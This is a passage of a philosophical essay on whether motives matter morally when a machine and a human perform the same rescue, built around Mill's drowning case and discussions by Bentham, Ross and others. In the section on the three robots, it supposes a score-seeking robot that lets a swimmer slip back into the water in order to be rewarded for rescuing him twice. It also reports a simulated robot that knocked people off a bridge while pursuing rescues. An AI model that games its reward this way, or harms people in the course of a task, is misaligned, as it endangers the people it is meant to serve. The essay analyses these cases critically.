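# Whether a machine's motives matter morally when it does the same good act as a human

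## What is the drowning case, and what changes when the rescuer is a machine?

The drowning case is an example in moral philosophy about whether the motive behind a good deed affects whether the deed is right. It comes from the second chapter of John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism* (1863). "He who saves a fellow creature from drowning does what is morally right," Mill wrote, whether he acts from duty or hopes for payment. Mill was writing about human rescuers, but engineers have since begun to build machines that pull people out of water. Such a machine may have no motive, or one only in a weak sense, and any motive it has came from the people who programmed or trained it. The swimmer is saved either way, so it is not obvious what moral difference the machine's motive, or lack of one, could make.

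### The complaint Mill was answering

Utilitarianism judges actions by how far they tend to promote happiness, with everyone's happiness counting equally. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Stuart Mill*, Mill published his defence of the theory as three articles in *Fraser's Magazine* in 1861 and as a book in 1863. Chapter II addresses common objections, including that the standard is too high for human beings because it seems to require people always to act out of concern for society at large. Hardly anyone acts this way. A man who jumps into a lake to save someone from drowning is thinking about that person, or perhaps about a reward, rather than the sum of human happiness.

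Mill replied that the complaint rests on confusing a rule of action with a motive. He held that people learn from ethics what their duties are and how to recognise them, but that no ethical system requires a feeling of duty to be their only motive for everything they do. He reckoned that people do ninety-nine hundredths of what they do from other motives, and rightly, as long as they don't break the rule of duty. He gave the rescuer as one example and a man who betrays a trusting friend as an opposite one. The betrayal is a crime even if the man does it to help another friend to whom he owes more.

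The later utilitarian Henry Sidgwick drew the same distinction. *Motive Utilitarianism* (Adams, 1976) quotes his view that making universal happiness the ultimate standard does not make universal benevolence the only right motive, or always the best one. Mill also thought that even the most virtuous man does not usually need to think beyond the particular people concerned, except to make sure that he is violating nobody's rights. If the standard of right action makes no demand about motives, a machine rescuer that never represents the general happiness does not fall short of the standard for that reason.

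Mill claimed that the motive "has nothing to do with the morality of the action", but he immediately added that it has much to do with the worth of the agent, so his claim doesn't imply that motives are unimportant.

### The terms

The *act* is what the rescuer does, in this case going into the lake, taking hold of the swimmer and bringing him ashore. The *intention* is what the rescuer wills to do, including the later steps of the plan. Someone who means to bring the swimmer in and call an ambulance has a different intention from someone who means to bring him in and rob him, though the two rescues might look the same at first. The *motive* is what moves the rescuer to will this, such as benevolence, duty or the hope of pay. Mill separated intention from motive in a footnote replying to a critic's example of a tyrant who saves his enemy from the sea only to torture him. He described the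 motive there as the feeling that makes the agent will the act, a description that is hard to apply to machines.

A *right act* is an act that morality requires or permits, whether or not the agent deserves credit for it. A *right-making reason* is a fact that makes an act right. The most obvious one for pulling the swimmer out is that he will otherwise drown. *Moral worth* is the credit an agent earns for a right act because of how or why the agent did it. Many people would give more credit to the rescuer who went in for the swimmer's sake than to the one who first asked about the fee. The *worth of the agent* is how good the rescuer's lasting character or dispositions are, regardless of what happened in this one case.

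The credit a person deserves for an act may not match the goodness of their character. A selfish man may for once jump in out of pity, and a generous one may do it because he badly needs the money. Mill made the related observation that a right action does not necessarily show a virtuous character, and that blameable actions often come from qualities that deserve praise.

### Five rescuers at one lake

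In each version of the drowning case, the same swimmer gets into trouble in the same lake, and a different rescuer pulls him out alive.

| Rescuer | What leads to the rescue | What might have led to something else |
|---|---|---|
| Dutiful human | The belief that one ought to save a drowning person | A duty elsewhere that seems more pressing |
| Paid human | The expectation of a reward | Nobody is offering one |
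| Fixed-rule robot | A written rule: retrieve any person-shaped object detected in water | The swimmer's shape is hidden under a capsized boat |
| Score-seeking robot | Rescues raise a score that its trainers set it to maximise | Some other behaviour raises the score more |
| Reason-guided robot | It represents the swimmer's danger as a reason and acts on it | It ranks another reason higher |

Early versions of the hardware for such rescues already exist. The German research organisation Fraunhofer has built an underwater vehicle that waits in a dock on the floor of a swimming pool. Fraunhofer's *An autonomous underwater robot saves people from drowning* describes how ceiling cameras detect a drowning person's position and movement pattern and send the coordinates to the vehicle, which finds the person and carries them to the surface. A newer prototype, the four-legged QuadBoat from researchers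 in Shenzhen and at the Stevens Institute of Technology in the United States, is meant to eventually lift people out of the water without human help. In July 2026 the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) reported that it had rescued dummies in 70% of pool trials and 50% of open-water trials, and that its 20-kilogram payload is too small for an adult. A machine that follows a rule about person-shaped objects follows it equally well whether it rescues a dummy or a person.

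The three robots differ in their software, which is close to designs that researchers have described or tried out. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple simulated world in which a robot has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. People wander around and sometimes fall into the river, where they drown unless the robot pulls them out. The robot can also knock people off the bridge by pushing past them. Dargasz (2025) built and tested robots for this world in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*.

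A designer can encode the moral side of the task as rewards, positive for each rescue and negative for pushing somebody in. Training then finds the behaviour with the highest expected total reward, and a drowning person affects the robot's choice only by changing that total. Alternatively, the designer can write rules that link a proposition such as "there is a drowning person in the water" to an obligation, and add a supervising program that blocks any move the rules forbid.

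The reason-based design also uses conditionals, but the robot acquires them from criticism. Baum and colleagues write them as default rules, which hold unless something more important defeats them:

- D → rescue (if a person is drowning, rescue them)
- B → wait (if a person is on the bridge, wait)

The robot's rules are ranked, and when it cannot obey two of them at once, it follows the higher one. If the robot passes a drowning person without helping, a "moral judge", either a human or a program standing in for one, tells it what it should have done and why. The robot then adds the missing rule or moves an existing one up the ranking, and from then on a filter removes every action that does not fit the obligation the robot derives from its rules.

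Described this way, the reason-guided robot looks much like a rule-following robot that learned its rules case by case. Baum and colleagues say their design "arguably" has an advantage in giving explicit justifications. The five rescuers at the lake are also simpler than anything an engineer would build. Dargasz's robot, for example, reasons its way to the conclusion *that* it must rescue, but it learned *how* to rescue from rewards, so part of it is score-trained.

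It is also not settled whether any of the three robots has a motive. Dargasz writes that artificial agents "lack genuine motives in the human sense" and bases her case for trusting them on reliable competence and a consistent, built-in willingness to do what they ought. The philosopher James Moor is more hopeful. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, he says robots may someday act ethically from moral understanding, at least in limited situations.

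### Three questions that the case runs together

In ordinary conversation, people often ask three questions at once: was the act right, does it earn the rescuer credit, and is the rescuer good? This does little harm when the rescuer is human.

Suppose an onlooker watches the fixed-rule robot bring the swimmer in and says, "The robot acted rightly." This could be a remark about the act: a man was drowning, morality required or at least permitted pulling him out, and the robot did so. It could also mean that the robot deserves some credit for the way it came to do the right thing. Suppose that credit requires the swimmer's danger to have played some part in causing the rescue. This robot checks only for a shape and for water, so it would have pulled in a bather floating safely on his back just as quickly. The onlooker's remark would then be true of the act but false as a claim about credit,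 without contradiction. Someone with another theory of credit may decide that the robot does deserve it, but that is still a separate question from whether the act was right. The same remark about the paid human would be ambiguous in the same way.

Baum and colleagues use two terms that capture part of the difference. They call an action morally *justifiable* when the reasons that exist, taken together, support it, and *justified* when the reasons the agent has support it. On most views, the danger to the swimmer makes the fixed-rule robot's rescue justifiable, but it is harder to say whether a rule about shapes gives the robot a reason of its own. Even calling an action justified does not settle who gets credit, because an agent can have an excellent reason and act on something else. The paid human, for example, may know that the swimmer is in danger and go in only for the money.

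A single rescue is too little evidence to show that the rescuer has a good character. Mill held that in the long run good actions are the best proof of a good character, and he refused to count any disposition as good if it mostly produces bad conduct. By that test, we would want to know what else the rescuer does. The human rescuers do many other things, but the fixed-rule robot may do almost nothing else, in which case it is unclear whether calling it "good" could mean anything more than that it works well.

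Mill's theory is mainly about acts. In the *Routledge Philosophy Guidebook to Mill on Utilitarianism* (1997), Crisp says he thinks this focus is too narrow and that a utilitarian should also ask about characters, motives and whole lives. Crisp also points out that utilitarians judge praising and blaming by the same standard as any other act. A utilitarian could therefore agree that the robot's rescue was right and still doubt that praising the robot would do any good.

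Motives may even affect whether the act is right. Parthemore and Whitby, in *Artefactual ethics as opportunity for rethinking "natural" ethics*, hold that an action is morally right only when its motivations, means and consequences are all right. They use the comparison with machines to criticise humans, who in their view have been far too lax about what they accept as right from one another.

Mill tied the morality of an action to what the agent wills, and he could take for granted that a rescuer wills something. Nobody thinks a current does right when it carries a swimmer to the beach, because a current doesn't act. If a machine wills nothing, perhaps its rescue is also just a fortunate event, and the only acts to judge are those of the people who built it and put it by the lake.

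Winfield (2025), a roboticist, asks his audience to imagine someone about to walk into a hole in the pavement. Most people would intervene. He attributes this both to their being good people and to their ability to predict the consequences of someone's actions. Human rescuers usually have both, so nobody needs to separate them. But an engineer can build a machine that has only the ability to predict, which raises the question of what, if anything, the machine is missing.

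### Agreement in one case and in every case

All five rescuers do the same thing at the lake. This is a *match in one case*, and they might still act differently in another situation. In a *full match*, two agents would do the same thing in every possible situation. Using machine learning notation, Baum and colleagues treat an agent's behaviour as a policy, π: S → A, which assigns an action to each state in a set S. Two agents match in a particular case s* if π₁(s*) = π₂(s*). They match fully if π₁(s) = π₂(s) for every s in S, where S must contain every possible situation, not only those someone has thought to test.

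Dargasz's results show that the weaker kind of match can guarantee little. She trained a reward-driven robot and a reason-based one in a world where people fell in at one dangerous spot on the shore, then ran each through 1,000 test episodes. The reward-driven robot made a rescue in all 877 episodes in which somebody fell in, and the reason-based robot in 536 out of 537, so they looked about equally good at rescuing. But the reason-based robot, which had learned to put rescue first, also pushed somebody off a bridge 17 times, while the reward-driven robot never did. When she moved the dangerous spot to one of the bridges, the reward-driven robot made 61 rescues out of 791, and the reason-based one 99 out of 396.

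Dargasz thinks the reason-based robot most likely kept heading for the old spot because the network that carries out its rescues had learned the old route. Training a new rescue network fixed the problem. These failures should not be treated as evidence about motives, just as nobody would conclude that a dutiful human did not mean to help because he could not swim and failed in deep water.

The same behaviour can look different depending on the motive one supposes. In another version of Dargasz's world, the reward-driven robot learned where a certain person would fall in, went there before finishing its delivery, and waited. A conscientious lifeguard might do the same, and so might a man paid for every rescue. Most people would be uneasy if they knew he was paid this way, if only because they would wonder whether he would prevent a fall if he could.

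That unease suggests one reason to care about motives even when two rescuers act the same way in one case, which is that motives help predict what they would do in others. The paid human may walk past a swimmer whose family has no money, and the score-seeking robot may abandon a rescue if its trainers change how it is scored. Someone could hold that motives matter only for this reason, and would not matter if we already knew how each rescuer would behave in all those other cases.

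That reason no longer applies if two rescuers would act the same way in every situation, because learning their motives would add nothing to what anyone knows about how they would act. Anyone who still thinks better of one rescuer must hold that motives matter in themselves.

It may be impossible for rescuers with different motives to match fully, which would mean acting alike in every possible situation. Some situations offer no reward, and if the paid human dives in there too, it seems odd to say that he does it for pay. But he could have a second motive. Today he dives in for the money, and without the money he would have done so from duty. His conduct then matches the dutiful human's in every situation, although his motive today was different. The score-seeking robot is harder to fit in, since a full match must cover situations in which its engineers have switched the score off. If it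 still rescues people there, its behaviour no longer gives anyone grounds for calling it score-seeking, and the evidence would have to come from inside the machine. Someone who thinks that a motive is only a pattern of behaviour will conclude that fully matched agents have the same motives and that the puzzle disappears. Someone who thinks, with Mill, that a motive is a feeling can hold that the difference remains even if no possible rescue would reveal it.

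## Why does Mill count the intention and not the motive?

Mill could describe a motive as a feeling and still deny that it affects whether an act is right. The Rev. J. Llewelyn Davies, a critic Mill praised for his fairness, thought the drowning case refuted this. Suppose a tyrant's enemy jumps into the sea to escape him, and the tyrant pulls him out in order to torture him more cruelly. Davies asked whether calling that rescue morally right would help anyone think clearly. It looks like any other rescue, but the tyrant's reason for doing it seems to keep it from being right.

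In Davies's second case, the act seems wrong but the motive is good. A man betrays a friend's trust because carrying it out would fatally harm the friend or someone close to him. Davies asks whether a utilitarian must call this a crime, just as if the man had acted from the meanest motive. Mill replied only to the case of the tyrant, but his reply extends easily to this one, because a man who breaks a trust to keep his friend alive intends something different from a man who breaks it and leaves his friend ruined.

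### The footnote

Mill answered in a long footnote that the tyrant and the dutiful rescuer differ in their acts, not only in their motives. He argued that the tyrant's rescue is the first step in a larger act that is "far more atrocious than leaving him to drown". No utilitarian would have disagreed, he wrote, if Davies had said that the rightness of a rescue depends on the intention. Mill thought Davies had confused motive with intention, a mistake he considered common enough to forgive.

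The argument has five steps:

1. The morality of an act depends entirely on the intention, which is what the agent wills to do.
2. The tyrant wills a rescue followed by torture. The dutiful rescuer wills only a rescue.
3. They therefore do different acts, and one can be wrong while the other is right.
4. Two rescuers who will the same thing from different motives do the same act.
5. A difference in motive that makes no difference in the act therefore makes none in its morality.

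Mill added that the motive still greatly affects how we judge the agent, especially when it shows a lasting character trait.

The condition in the fifth step is easy to miss. Mill may have meant that motives never change the act, or that they sometimes do and then matter morally. The second reading is more natural and makes his position milder. For example, a man who rescues a swimmer he despises may drag him in by the hair, and then his contempt has changed the act.

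Ridge's *Mill's Intentions and Motives* (2002) reports that Mill added this reply to the tyrant case as a footnote in the second edition, and that some modern versions of the book leave it out. In *Consequentialism, Moral Motivation and the Deontic Relevance of Motives*, Steven Sverdlik finds the footnote less persuasive than the drowning passage it defends. He also observes that Mill added to that passage without withdrawing it, so Mill presumably still believed it.

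### Bentham's distinction

Mill wrote that no point had cost utilitarians more trouble to explain than this one, and he singled out Jeremy Bentham, the older philosopher whose work had converted him to utilitarianism. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (Bentham, 1789), Bentham says that an intention can concern an act, its consequences or both, and that the causes of an intention are called motives. He illustrates the kinds of intention with the death of King William II of England, whom Sir Walter Tyrrel shot during a stag hunt:

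| What Tyrrel has in mind | How Bentham classifies the king's death |
|---|---|
| He never thinks of hitting the king | Unintentional |
| He aims at the stag, sees that he is as likely to hit the king, and shoots anyway | Obliquely intentional |
| He wants the king dead out of hatred and for no other reason | Directly and ultimately intentional |
| He kills the king in order to rob the body | Directly but only mediately intentional |

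A consequence is *directly* intentional if the prospect of it helped lead the person to act, and *obliquely* intentional if the person only foresaw that it was likely. A directly intended consequence is *ultimate* if the person wanted it for itself and *mediate* if the person wanted it as a step towards something else.

Bentham draws equally fine distinctions in his chapter on motives. The motives that matter to him are those that move a "sensitive being" to act by influencing its will. In his example, someone runs out of the house because the neighbour's house is on fire. Being burnt is a motive "in prospect", an event that has not happened and that the person wants to avoid. The fear of being burnt is a motive "in esse", because it exists now. Bentham thought this fear is the motive closest to the act, and it resembles what Mill later called the feeling that makes the agent will the act.

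Bentham did not condemn acts by their motives because, as Sverdlik explains, he held that no kind of motive is bad in itself and that every kind can lead to good or bad acts, depending on the person's beliefs and circumstances. The wish to stay alive, for example, may lead someone to kill in one situation and to save a life in another. Bentham also thought the law was right to punish cruelty for the sake of one's father as severely as cruelty for one's own sake. Adams adds that Bentham judged motives by the intentions they produce, because he believed that most of a motive's important effects come through those intentions.

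### Why is payment a motive and torture part of the intention?

In Bentham's terms, the paid rescuer and the tyrant both intend the rescue only as a means to an ultimate end, which is money for the rescuer and torture for the tyrant. It isn't obvious why Mill should put the money under "motive" and the torture under "intention".

The philosopher Claire Benn illustrates this difficulty with three rescuers in *Intentions, Motives and Supererogation* (Benn, 2018). Amy saves a drowning man because she feels for him, Beth because she wants her name in the newspaper, and Clara because she wants to torture him later. Clara does intend to save him, since she cannot torture him if he drowns. She differs from Beth because she also intends to torture him, but Beth differs from Amy in the same way, because she also intends to get into the newspaper.

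Benn argues against the view that whether an act is supererogatory, meaning good beyond what duty requires, depends on the agent's intentions and not on the motive. She argues that defenders of this view have two ways to deal with an agent who has several intentions. They can say that one good intention is enough, but then Clara's rescue is supererogatory, and so is the help of a confidence trickster who fills in an elderly neighbour's paperwork to get at his bank account. Or they can say that every intention counts, including the agent's ends, but then Beth's selfish aim counts against her, and the view differs little from one based on motives.

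Lawyers have had similar trouble. Binder (2002), in *The Rhetoric of Motive and Intent*, describes how twentieth-century legal scholars tried to treat the nearer goal as the intention and the more remote goal as the motive. He objects that a person may have a long series of goals, each near compared with the next and remote compared with the one before. The test would also give Mill the wrong result, because torture is the tyrant's remote goal, so it would be his motive and Davies would be right.

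Mill's description of the rescue as the first step of an act suggests a different test, which is whether the rescuer will carry out the next step himself. This test doesn't reliably separate the tyrant from the rescuer who wants to be paid. The tyrant may employ a torturer instead of doing the torturing himself, and nobody would think better of the rescue for that. Somebody else will hand over the rescuer's money, but he may have to send a bill first, which is an act of his own.

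A better defence separates the event a person expects from the feeling that the expectation produces. Binder notes that the utilitarians thought of intentions as cognitive states, unlike desires. Roger Crisp, in the *Routledge Philosophy Guidebook to Mill on Utilitarianism*, says that Mill understood intention as the foresight of consequences. On his reading, the footnote means that an act's morality depends on its foreseeable consequences. *The Significance of Tendencies and Intentions in the Moral Philosophy of J. S. Mill* (2004) also finds a theory of foreseeable consequences in Mill, and says that the theory relies on an unorthodox use of "intention".

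If "intention" has this meaning, receiving the money is part of the paid rescuer's intention, just as the torture is part of the tyrant's. Their motives are then only the feelings behind the acts, which are hatred in the tyrant and, in Mill's original example, "the hope of being paid" in the rescuer. In the paid rescue, the swimmer lives and somebody pays a fee, and nothing in that whole plan is bad enough to make the rescue wrong. The tyrant's rescue is wrong because his plan ends in torture.

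We can test this by swapping the feelings. An official who hates nobody might pull a fugitive from the sea because he sincerely believes it is his duty to have him tortured. His motive is better than the tyrant's, but his plan is the same, and it is hard to see the act as any less wrong. Another man might loathe a drowning swimmer and save him only for the pleasure of knowing that the swimmer owes him his life. If he plans nothing further, Mill can call the rescue right but still think badly of the rescuer.

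This also lets Mill accept the second of Benn's options. He can count all of Beth's intentions, including the one about the newspaper, because he judges an intention by its likely effect on people's happiness, not by whether it is selfish. A short item in the local paper would affect that very little. Benn's argument is more troublesome for someone who wants to call Beth's act heroic while ignoring why she did it.

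But it exposes a weakness in Mill's claim about the tyrant. Benn points out that Clara has so far only saved the man. Following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, she adds that an impermissible end doesn't make the means impermissible, since otherwise Clara would be forbidden to save him. Mill compared the tyrant's whole plan with leaving the enemy to drown, but the tyrant could also have pulled the man out and let him go, which would have begun with the same rescue. It would therefore be more exact to call the plan wrong than the rescue.

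### May a utilitarian treat the two differently?

Ridge begins from the thought that utilitarians, who care about consequences, should treat motives and intentions alike, because either can affect what happens. Sverdlik tentatively attributes to Mill an argument against counting motives. The argument is that an act's rightness depends on its consequences, while a motive is one of its causes and is already in the past by the time the agent acts. If this argument worked, it would also exclude intentions, since the tyrant forms his plan before he enters the water. Mill therefore needs another reason for counting intentions but not motives.

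Ridge finds part of the reason in Mill's theory of action. In *A System of Logic*, Mill wrote that an action is a series of two things, a volition or intention and the effect that follows from it. The intention is therefore part of the action, while the motive is a cause outside it. A different intention makes a different action, even if the bodies move in the same way. In *Mill's Puzzling Footnote*, Dancy (2000) discusses several interpretations of the note, and Ridge reports that Dancy favours a similar reading of the tyrant case.

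Ridge recognises that a definition alone can't settle the matter. He compares counting actions to counting books. David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* is one book, but its three parts are also called books, so a single copy can be counted as one book or three. Either count is reasonable as long as people know which they are using. Far more depends on how Mill counts actions, because the count determines whether someone did right or wrong, so he needs a reason for sorting them by intention.

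Ridge looks for the answer in the fifth chapter of *Utilitarianism*, where Mill says that calling an act wrong implies that the person ought to be punished for it in some way, whether by the law, other people's opinion or a guilty conscience. On Ridge's interpretation, people call acts right or wrong to get others to do them or stop doing them. Someone who tells a man that a particular act was wrong is trying to make him feel guilty, while someone who calls him a coward is trying to make him feel ashamed and is criticising the motives he usually acts from.

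The tyrant probably cannot stop hating his enemy just because someone threatens him with prison, but he can decide not to torture him. If blame and punishment mainly affect what people choose to do, it makes sense for a utilitarian to call the choice wrong and deal with the hatred in some other way.

This is a fairly good reason when the agent is human, but it depends on human psychology. Engineers can change what a score-seeking robot pursues by editing the score, which may be easier than correcting its plans one at a time, and they have no use for guilt. If wrongness attaches to intentions because blame can change them, the reason for leaving motives out is much weaker for a machine whose makers can change both its intentions and its motives.

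Crisp's reading gives a different reason, which doesn't depend on blame. What an agent foresees is a guide to what the act will probably do, and once the foreseen consequences are known, the feeling behind the act adds nothing. Crisp distinguishes *objective* rightness, which depends on what actually produces the most happiness, from *subjective* rightness, which depends on what the agent could reasonably expect to produce it. Suppose the tyrant dies on the beach and his enemy walks away. The rescue was objectively right, because it turned out well, but subjectively wrong, because the tyrant expected it to lead to torture. Mill's footnote makes sense as a claim about subjective rightness, but it would be false as a claim about objective rightness, since an intention that is never carried out doesn't change the total happiness. Utilitarians who adopt the footnote also have to accept that foresight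 is limited. Adams thinks that expected consequences can be a rough guide to short-term results, but calls it "wildly and implausibly optimistic" to suppose that people foresee long-term ones.

Even so, a utilitarian cannot say that motives never matter to rightness. Sverdlik imagines two teenagers who are each expected to visit their grandmother. One likes playing cards with her. The other finds the visits disagreeable and comes only from duty, which the grandmother can tell. He assigns units of happiness to each choice:

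| | Visit: teenager + grandmother | Stay away: teenager + grandmother |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoys the visits | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 − 5 = 5 |
| Visits from duty | −5 − 5 = −10 | 10 − 5 = 5 |

The first teenager does right to visit and the second does wrong, because their motives differ. Sverdlik built the example to produce this result, but one such case is enough to refute the claim that motives are always irrelevant. The example is less damaging to Mill's footnote, where he claims only that a motive makes no moral difference when it makes no difference to the act. A visit from someone visibly bored is arguably a different act from a cheerful one. Sverdlik thinks such cases are rare and occur mostly in personal relations, and he accepts that saving someone from drowning is right whatever the motive.

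### The tyrant's robot

Suppose the tyrant stays on the beach and sends a robot into the sea. In one version, he gives it the whole plan, which is to bring the man in, carry him to the cellar and torture him. In the other, he gives it only the goal of getting the man out of the water and keeps the rest to himself. An observer could not tell the two versions apart until the robot reached the shore.

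Whether a machine can intend anything is disputed. Ridge notes that Mill's wording identifies the intention with *what* the agent wills, and a stored plan at least supplies that. If having a plan and acting on it is enough for intention, the robot with the whole plan does what the tyrant did in Davies's example. Its rescue is the first step of an act of torture, and the act is wrong. The case separates motive from intention unusually well because the robot acts on the plan without feeling the tyrant's hatred. On Mill's view, the absence of hatred makes no difference to whether the act is wrong.

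When the robot's only goal is to retrieve the man, Mill's definition of an action in the *Logic* suggests that the robot's intention and the tyrant's fix two different acts. An action is a volition together with its effect, and here two volitions lead to the same effect, a man lying alive on the beach. The tyrant sends the robot as the first step towards torture, while the robot retrieves the man. A human lifeguard deceived by the tyrant would be in the same position as the robot, and few people would say that the lifeguard did wrong.

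An example from Bentham supports this division. You intend to run at a man and knock him down, but before you have done anything about it, somebody else runs into him of his own accord. You wanted the man to fall, but Bentham says the fall was not intentional on your part, because it did not come from any act of yours. By the same reasoning, the tyrant's later torture is not part of the robot's act. The example doesn't excuse the tyrant, because he sent the robot into the water and it did not go of its own accord. The act was therefore his from its first stage.

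A harder case is a robot whose only goal is retrieval but which can also predict what the tyrant will do. If the intention is what the agent wills, the robot still intends only a rescue. If the intention includes what the agent foresees, the robot also intends the torture, just as Tyrrel intended the king's death when he aimed at the stag knowing he might hit the king. On this second view, a designer could turn a right act into a wrong one by installing software that predicts the torture but doesn't affect what the robot does.

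That result is hard to accept. Foresight matters in humans because they can act on it. A lifeguard who learns of the tyrant's plan can land the man further down the coast, and Tyrrel could have lowered his bow. A robot cannot act on a prediction that has no effect on its choices, so Mill's view is more plausible if it counts only foresight that the agent can use.

### What follows for the three robots at the lake

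The reason-guided robot represents the swimmer's danger and acts to end it, so if the robot intends anything, it intends a rescue, and the rescue is right. Mill would not call it more right than the paid man's rescue.

The score-seeking robot resembles the paid man as long as it plans only to bring the swimmer ashore. Its motive is a higher score, as his is the fee, and the act is right. But its training might have taught it that it can raise the score twice by letting the swimmer slip back into the water and rescuing him again. If the robot plans this from the beginning, the first rescue is a step in that plan, and its intention has the same structure as the tyrant's. That plan can make the act wrong, even though pursuing a score does not.

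The fixed-rule robot is the awkward case because its rule concerns person-shaped objects in water and contains nothing about drowning or death. Benn borrows an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man knows that he is sawing a plank but not that it is Smith's plank. He can therefore intend his act under the first description and not the second. If the robot intends anything, it intends to retrieve an object of a certain shape. There is nothing wrong with that, so its act is at least permissible. But Mill said that the man who saves a fellow creature from drowning does right, and the robot does not intend to save anyone. Someone who follows the footnote strictly should hesitate to say that the robot did right *by saving a life*, although it did save one.

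The *Logic* defines an action as an intention together with its effect. On that definition, a machine that has no intention does not act, and its rescue is neither right nor wrong. A utilitarian could still rank the machine's possible movements by how much happiness each would produce and call the best one objectively right, but the footnote would have no bearing on that ranking.

Mill's test would then apply to the people who built the robot and put it by the water. They did not know who would fall in, but Bentham allows an intention to cover whichever of several outcomes occurs, as when Tyrrel means to hit the king's hand or his leg or both. A town council that installs a fixed-rule robot to keep bathers from drowning intends to rescue whoever gets into trouble. A tyrant could install an identical robot on the shore below his prison to recapture people who try to swim away. The council's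 act would be right and the tyrant's wrong, though both robots would do the same thing for a man in the water.

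## Do other theories let the motive decide whether an act is right?

Mill had utilitarian reasons for holding that the motive does not affect whether an act is right. W. D. Ross, an Oxford philosopher of the early twentieth century, agreed with him about motive even though he rejected utilitarianism. Ross thought that a promise can bind people even when keeping it would do no more good than breaking it, but he denied that anyone ever has a duty to act from a particular motive.

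Ross describes a man who pays a debt only because he is afraid of a lawsuit. Some people say the man has done right, while others refuse to say so because they see nothing of moral value in what he did. In the first chapter of *The Right and the Good* (1930), Ross proposed to separate the *act* (the thing done) from the *action* (the doing of it from a certain motive). Acts are right or wrong, and actions are morally good or bad. The debtor's act is right, but his action has no moral worth, and Ross could say the same of the paid rescuer at the lake.

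Ross's terms fit a machine more easily than Mill's do. Mill held that there is no action without a volition, whereas Ross described an act as the initiation of a change in the state of affairs. A fixed-rule robot that drags a man ashore initiates a change, but so does a falling tree. Ross was thinking of agents who have duties, and he never had to say what besides people might have them.

### Can anyone be obliged to have a motive?

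Ross's first argument starts from the principle, usually credited to Kant, that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. He gave the details in *Foundations of Ethics* (1939), the book of his Gifford Lectures, in a chapter the Gifford Archives keep under the title *The General Nature of What Is Right*. To act from love, he says, is to think that an act would promote somebody's welfare, to desire that welfare, and to act for that reason. Nobody can produce the thought or the desire by choosing to. People can cultivate motives over time, but a duty applies now, and the act is the only part that anyone can choose now. A man on the shore who doesn't care about the swimmer can still choose to go in, even though he can't make himself care in time.

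In *The Right and the Morally Good*, a commentary on Ross's 1930 chapter, Crisp doubts the principle that "ought" implies "can". If "ought" only means "has most reason to", people can have reason to do the impossible. Someone being charged by a tiger has a reason to jump six feet in the air and stay there. The principle is more plausible if "ought" implies that the person would be to blame for failing, since it seems unfair to blame people for failing to do what they could not do. Ross probably needs that meaning, which is natural when asking what a bystander must do for a drowning man.

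Crisp's other, stronger objection is that many rescuers already have a good motive. A woman who pities the swimmer and also hopes for a fee can apparently act from pity, and the 1930 argument doesn't rule out a duty to do so. Ross had an answer by the time of the Gifford Archives lecture. Suppose someone wishes one person well and another person harm, and could act on either wish. He ought to do the kind act because it will help somebody, not because he would be doing it from love. Ross added that people deciding what to do are choosing between acts, not between the motives already moving them.

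Whether the argument carries over to a machine depends on who chooses the machine's motive. An engineer can decide whether a robot pursues a score or responds to danger, and can change that decision later. But Ross's principle concerns what the agent with the duty can do, and the robot in the lake has no more control over whether it pursues a score than the paid man has over his greed. The engineer's control gives the engineer a duty to act, namely to write one objective rather than another. Ross's theory has room for such a duty, since he thought that building a good character was one of a person's main duties, and that people have a special responsibility for their own character because they have more control over it than over anybody else's. The makers of present machines have more control over the machines' dispositions than the machines do, so by Ross's reasoning the special responsibility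 would be theirs.

Ross's first argument relies on a fact about human beings that need not hold for every possible agent. A machine that could instantly rewrite its own objective would be an exception. Suppose a rescue robot has two settings, one that pursues the score and one that responds to the swimmer's danger, and can switch between them as it enters the water. "Ought implies can" would not rule out a duty for this robot to rescue from a particular motive. Ross could reply that the robot's duty is to switch the setting and fetch the swimmer, and that it will switch from whatever motive it has at the time. That is a fair reply, but a duty to switch and then act under the new setting is hard to tell apart from a duty to act from a certain motive.

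### The regress

Ross's second argument would apply even to the robot with two settings, but it concerns only one motive, the sense of duty. Suppose that a rescuer's whole duty is to rescue the swimmer from a sense of duty. The sense of duty must be the thought that rescuing him is her duty, so the claim becomes:

1. Her duty is to rescue him from the thought that *her duty is to rescue him*.

The thought in italics leaves out the motive. According to the claim, it is therefore mistaken, because her duty was never simply to rescue him. Correcting it gives:

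2. Her duty is to rescue him from the thought that *her duty is to rescue him from the thought that her duty is to rescue him*.

The last few words now contain the same mistake, and every further correction repeats it at the end. Ross also made the same point about advice, arguing that anyone who tells her to act from duty is asking her to act on an assumption the adviser believes is false.

Crisp replies that there is a contradiction only if the claim and the thought inside it are both meant as complete accounts of duty. The claim can be a complete account while the thought covers only what should motivate her. Nobody finds it puzzling that a person might have a duty to help others out of concern for them, even though someone moved by that concern isn't thinking about the duty.

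Walschots (2022), in *Kant and the Duty to Act from Duty*, separates Ross's regress from another that has worried Kant scholars. If people must fulfil every duty from duty, that requirement is itself a duty, which they must also fulfil from duty, and so on without end. Walschots thinks a bigger difficulty than either regress is that a duty to act from duty would require people to choose their motives at will, which they cannot do. Kant made the same point about the command to love one's neighbour. Ross first took Kant for an opponent, but by 1939 he read Kant as saying that the motive determines an action's moral worth, not its rightness.

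If Walschots is right, the regress only becomes pressing for an agent that can choose its motives, like the robot with two settings. Even the robot's instruction could avoid the regress by telling it to rescue the swimmer *because he is in danger*, which doesn't mention duty. Ross conceded that his argument does not apply to motives other than duty, and for those he argued only that it would be paradoxical to require some other motive but never the highest one. Crisp observes that many philosophers would now rank concern for others above the sense of duty, and they will see no paradox. Ross has a stronger case for the more modest conclusion in the Gifford Archives lecture that nobody can act from a sense of duty unless there is already something they have a duty to do, whatever their motive.

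### The doctor who dislikes her patient

Ross also appealed to how people try to find out what they ought to do. They consider promises and the effects on other people. Examining their own motives may keep them from fooling themselves, but it doesn't show them which act is their duty.

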